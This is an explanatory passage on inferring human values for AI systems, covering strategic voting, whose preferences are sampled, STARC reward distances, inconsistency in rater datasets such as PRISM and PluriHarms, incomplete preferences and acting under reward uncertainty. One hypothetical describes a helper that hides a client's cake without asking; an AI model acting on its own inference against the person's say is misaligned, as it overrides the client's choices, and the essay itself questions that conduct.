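Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance will sometimes give somebody a reason to lie, unless one person always decides the outcome or no more than two options can win. Drawing one person at random and following their first choice gives nobody a reason to lie, but it ignores compromises that everyone would accept.

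*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a more practical approach from auctions. Researchers train a neural network to decide who wins and what they pay. During training, they search for the lie that would benefit each bidder most, and penalise the network for that benefit. If the search misses the best lie, the auction will seem more resistant to lying than it is. An auction can also charge people for what they get, but someone who compares chatbot answers isn't charged for exaggerating.

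### Whose preferences count

An aggregation rule can only combine the preferences of the people whose answers it receives. Halpern and colleagues note that the usual methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If annotators instead want different things, the result depends heavily on who they are.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method relies partly on a written list of principles, which a model uses to judge responses. This makes some of the values easier to inspect. But Halpern and colleagues observe that the principles themselves still have to be aggregated, since people disagree about them and someone has to decide what to do when principles conflict. Saffron Huang and colleagues published a version in 2024 that drew its principles from members of the public.

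The Pell Grant example shows why the choice of whose preferences to include can matter more than the rule for combining them. If poorer students make up 20% of users, averaging utilities could still give their needs enough weight. But if they never use the chatbot because nobody told them they could afford college, the data won't include their preferences.

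## Testing whether the inferred values are the right ones

Machine learning researchers usually check a model by fitting it to part of the data and seeing how well it predicts the rest. Ziebart and colleagues did this with their data on taxi drivers. This check can show that an account of someone's values is wrong, but passing it is weak evidence that the account is right.

A prediction depends on both the planner and the reward function, so accurate predictions don't show that the observer has inferred the right values. Suppose someone eats a slice of cake every evening in January and February. An observer who studies them in January will predict February's choices with 100% accuracy, whether the observer thinks the person loves cake, gives in to temptation, or hates cake and always does what they like least. A low score is more useful because it reveals an error. If the observer predicts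 that a diner will order salad on 95% of evenings and the diner orders it on 70%, then the planner or the reward function is wrong, though the score doesn't show which. To test how the observer has divided behaviour into values and errors, we need evidence other than more choices of the same kind.

### Simulated people

One option is to test the inference method on a simulated person whose values we already know. The researcher writes down a reward function and a planner, generates choices from them, gives the method only the choices, and compares the rewards it infers with the original ones. Chan and colleagues tested their models of bias this way, and so did Shah and colleagues.

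Whether the inferred rewards count as correct depends on how the researcher compares them with the true ones. Suppose a simulated diner's true rewards are 1 for salad, 0.9 for fruit and 0 for a burger, and the method infers 1 for salad, 0 for fruit and 0.9 for a burger. The method has found the best dish, so it passes the weakest measure in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, which requires only that the inferred rewards lead to equally good actions. It would fail the paper's stricter measures, which compare the predicted choice probabilities or the rewards themselves. The error matters when the salad runs out and a helper relying on the inferred rewards brings the diner a burger instead of fruit. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore separately reports the error in the inferred rewards in the environment where the method learned them and the regret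 when someone uses them in another environment.

A method that fails on simulated people who follow its assumptions probably won't work on real people. But a method can pass just because the researcher gave the simulated people the same planner that the method assumes. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study that found observable differences between human data and data simulated under the standard assumptions. A harder test is to simulate people with biases that the method doesn't account for.

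### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them, because equivalent rewards can look very different and opposite rewards can look similar. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that avoid this. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and the calculation has three steps:

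1. Remove potential shaping and redistribution. One way is to pick any fixed policy π and replace the reward for each step with

   E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

   where V is the value of following π. This is how much better the action is than carrying on with π.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. (If every entry is zero, leave it alone.)
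3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results. Halving it here gives 0 only for rewards that rank all policies the same way, and 1 for exact opposites.

For the person who walks home through the park, let π be a coin toss between walking and taking the bus. Under the plain rewards, walking is worth 9 and the bus 8, so the coin toss is worth 8.5. Step 1 gives 0.5 for setting out on foot, −0.5 for the bus, and 0 for going on from the park, where there is nothing to decide. The shaped rewards give the same numbers. For someone who gets 9.5 from the bus but otherwise has the plain rewards, the signs for walking and the bus are reversed.

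| Compared with the plain rewards | Distance between the raw numbers | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped rewards | 6.7 | 0 |
| Bus worth 9.5 instead of 8 | 1.5 | 1 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward function. Write J₁(π) for the value of a policy under the true rewards R₁. If a helper who believes R₂ switches from π₁ to a policy π₂ that looks at least as good, then

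J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. A similar bound holds from below, so a large distance means that some such switch would do real damage. Any other distance with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret. Two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD, which remove potential shaping but not redistribution, reached about 0.78. For a simulated robot arm that moves continuously, the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. They got 0.90 for two reward functions whose true distance was zero and 1.71 for a reward with the opposite sign, on a scale without the halving. The estimates put the rewards in the right order but were not useful as absolute numbers.

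The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such distances are particularly suitable when the data include the true rewards. Nobody has the true rewards for a real person, but an observer can still measure the distance between two candidate reward functions to see whether they differ enough to matter. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a simpler method, which compares how two reward functions rank a set of possible paths. This doesn't require training a policy, but the set has to be large and varied.

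### Moving the person somewhere else

With a real person, an observer can change the environment and see whether the inferred values still predict what the person does. In the original example, a cake-first person eats the cake on 90% of evenings wherever it is, while a weight-first person eats it on 90% of evenings if it is on the counter and 20% otherwise. Months of observation with the cake on the counter left the odds even, because both kinds of person behave the same way there. If the observer then puts the cake in a cupboard for a week and the person eats it on only one of the seven evenings, the odds become about 58,000 to 1 in favour of weight first.

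This separates the two accounts because the observer stated in advance what each would predict. Another account, that the person values cake only when it is in plain sight, would still fit both the counter and the cupboard. If the person had eaten cake on three or four evenings out of seven, both original accounts would have predicted poorly, and the observer would not know whether to revise the planner or the rewards. No test of this kind can rule out the negated pair.

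Villin and colleagues show that their guarantee about new environments still holds when the observer is wrong about the expert's noise constant, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour. The guarantee is therefore weaker for someone who gives in to temptation every evening than for a skilled driver.

### Asking for a considered judgement

A helper could also describe to the person what it would do based on the inferred values, such as hiding the cake, and ask whether they would welcome that. The inference has failed if the person understands the plan, has time to think, and still rejects it on several different days. Accepting the plan in one wording and rejecting it in another is also a bad sign.

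An observer who has already used the person's regrets to fit the planner needs new judgements to test it. The observer should also describe the rival accounts as carefully as their own, because someone might agree to almost anything if it is explained persuasively enough. Even then, the test rests on the normative assumption that considered judgements are better evidence of values than hasty ones.

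The observer also has to choose whether to test the inferred values against what the person wants now or what they would want if they knew the facts. de Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health, and who would otherwise not smoke. He leaves open whether a machine should help them smoke. The two tests can give opposite results, and an observer who doesn't choose one beforehand can pick whichever result they like.

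### Changing the prior and the language

Repeating an inference with a different prior takes very little work. In the salad example, after ten dinners the probability that the person prefers salad was 0.68 under the flat prior and 0.35 under the prior that favoured indifference. After forty dinners, the figures were 0.96 and 0.86. The choice of prior matters less as more dinners are observed, though it still makes some difference after forty.

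More data never closes the gap between a reward function and its negative, and which one the simplicity prior favors can depend on the programming language. So an observer should write out the main candidates in several reasonable languages. If a conclusion changes with the language and more data doesn't help, the observer should treat it as unsupported by the choices. Agreement between languages is weaker evidence, because the same few people probably chose them all and the languages may share a bias.

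### Do people's answers reflect stable preferences?

All of these tests depend on people having stable values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that much of the data developers use to train language models reflects such values. They examined the datasets PRISM, in which people score chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt is. A program found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and the researchers called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

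| | Inconsistent pairs | Rate for the median person |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a second that differed only in its technical wording. Of 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave different scores to the same exchange, the researchers judged 25 to be non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 to be constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

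The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters were also more lenient, giving scores about 13 points lower on average. For this result, the researchers used another measure of consistency, which compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary within random groups of that person's ratings. The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

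There is good evidence of some instability, but the rates are hard to interpret. A robustness check in the same paper gives 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, from a far larger set of pairs. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations come from pairs where the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful, so a careful rater should have scored the two differently. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the observations differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. The second measure has a similar problem, because prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 100 to every alarming prompt will also look consistent, which might explain part of the link with severity.

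The reversals came from simulated panels of five raters. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels included only the more consistent half of raters, but 11 changed when they included only the less consistent half. Some of the changes may therefore come from using small panels drawn from different pools. Most raters varied less within a theme than chance would predict, so their answers carried information. The 44 cases were all inconsistent, and the researchers sorted them by their own judgement, so the results don't show how common non-attitudes are. No one tested whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

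A shift of 15 points needn't change which of two answers somebody prefers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests directly whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared two chatbot answers to their own past questions, and ten of them came back three days later to repeat 75 of the comparisons. They chose the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but it suggests how to read a model's scores on held-out choices. Someone who picks one of two answers with probability 0.85 each time will make the same choice twice about 74% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Even a perfect model of this person would predict only 85% of their choices.

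### There may be no utility function to find

The deeper objection to treating inconsistency as noise around a settled preference is that many people's preferences are incomplete. Suppose someone can't decide between becoming a musician and becoming a lawyer. If the two careers had equal utility for them, an extra £500 a year for the lawyer would settle it. But they may feel just as torn as before, because they neither prefer one career nor value the two equally. No utility function can represent this. An observer who forces them to choose will record an arbitrary choice and wrongly report indifference.

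Constructed preferences are a problem even when people always give a definite answer. In a well-known experiment, people chose differently when told that a treatment had a 90% survival rate than when told it had a 10% mortality rate. If someone reliably accepts the treatment under the first description and refuses it under the second, no utility function over outcomes fits both choices, and more observations would only confirm the inconsistency. The observer could call one description misleading, but the choices don't show which one, and the person may have had no preference until someone asked.

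Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target even where they exist. In their view, people build preferences out of reasons and values, and a utility function represents only the resulting preferences. Two people may refuse meat equally firmly, one because of animal cruelty and the other because of the taste. The same utility function describes both until someone offers them lab-grown meat. They also argue that people can't always put different values on a single scale, that rational agents needn't maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory provides no way to judge which preferences are acceptable. They would keep reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For other tasks, they want AI systems to follow standards that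 suit their social role, such as being a good assistant, and that are negotiated by everyone affected.

That proposal would change some verdicts. A helper that correctly infers that its client puts weight first, and then hides the cake without asking, arguably isn't a good assistant. But the proposal still requires inference, because a good assistant has to work out whether its client would like the cake hidden. People who disagree about the standards also need a way to combine their views, which brings back many of the difficulties of aggregation.

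A more modest reply is that an approximate utility function can still guide action. Each option could get a range instead of a single number, say 4 to 6 for law, 3 to 7 for music, and −50 to −40 for a job that ruins the person's health. The helper can't rank the first two and should leave that choice to the person, but it can safely steer them away from the third. Noisy choices can be useful too. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from. They object to treating all variation this way, since some answers reflect no preference and others depend on wording or order. An observer can test for wording effects by asking the same question in two ways. If a person picks A 60% of the time under each wording, a small utility difference describes them well. If they pick it 90% of the time under one wording and 30%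 under the other, the average is the same, but the option they usually choose depends on the wording.

### Inferring values from other values

de Font-Reaulx also thinks a bare utility function leaves out too much, but he concludes that observers should model the reasons as well. He proposes that the value of an outcome o is whatever reward it has in itself, plus the difference it makes to other things the person values:

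V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) is the expected value of x if o happens minus its expected value if o doesn't, where x is something that may or may not happen. Both expected values use the person's own probabilities for what would follow if someone brought o about, so mere correlation between o and x doesn't count as impact.

Suppose Miriam, the woman in his vaccination example, values having the flu at −100 and thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4% (these numbers are invented). The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she dislikes the needle by 1, being vaccinated is worth 5 to her. An observer who records only that she values vaccination would expect her to get vaccinated every year. Knowing why she values it would let the observer predict that she will stop if she learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work, since being vaccinated would then be worth −1 to her.

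The same reasoning applies to values that people have never shown, such as a stranger's wish not to find a scorpion in the bedroom. It also partly addresses the objection about constructed preferences. If people work out many of their preferences when they need them, those preferences may vary with what comes to mind while the underlying values stay fairly stable.

De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but reports no experiment. The observer still has to infer the person's basic values and beliefs, so the ambiguity moves to those. His formula also adds up all values on a single scale. He cites neuroscientific evidence that the brain does something like this, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people can always compare their values this way. The example of the would-be musician seems to support their doubt, at least for some choices.

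### Acting on what remains uncertain

A helper may have to act before anyone settles these questions. Suppose the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of a reward function over its negative for one part of a person's values, and an action is worth +10 under the reward function and −10 under its negative. The action's average value is (8/9) × 10 − (1/9) × 10, or about 7.8. The helper could instead take a safe action worth 3 in either case. The 3 must come from other parts of the person's values, since anything worth 3 under a reward function is worth −3 under its negative. Or the helper could first ask whether the person wants the risky action, and take the safe one if the answer is no.

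| Rule | Average value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best average | 7.8 | −10 |
| Choose the best worst case | 3 | 3 |
| Ask, if the answer is always right | 9.2 | 3 |
| Ask, if the answer is right 90% of the time | 8.5 | −10 |

Averaging uses everything the observer has learned, but its result depends on the odds. If a different programming language could shift the odds by 3 bits in either direction, they might be anywhere from 1:1 to 64:1, and the average could be from 0 to 9.7. At the low end, the safe act is better. Averaging also treats one large mistake like many small ones, which is reasonable for dinners but not for irreversible choices.

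The worst-case rule doesn't use the odds, so it would select the safe act even if the odds against the worst case were a million to one. It also requires a limited list of candidates, because no act is safe if every reward function remains possible.

Asking looks best in the table, as long as its gain outweighs the burden of the question. The gain is 1.4 if the answer is always right and 0.7 if it is right nine times out of ten. But asking can't rule out the full negated pair, so it helps only if the helper assumes that people's answers tend to reflect what they want. With that assumption, the helper can also run a small test, such as hiding the cake for one evening, telling the person which cupboard it is in, and seeing whether they get it.
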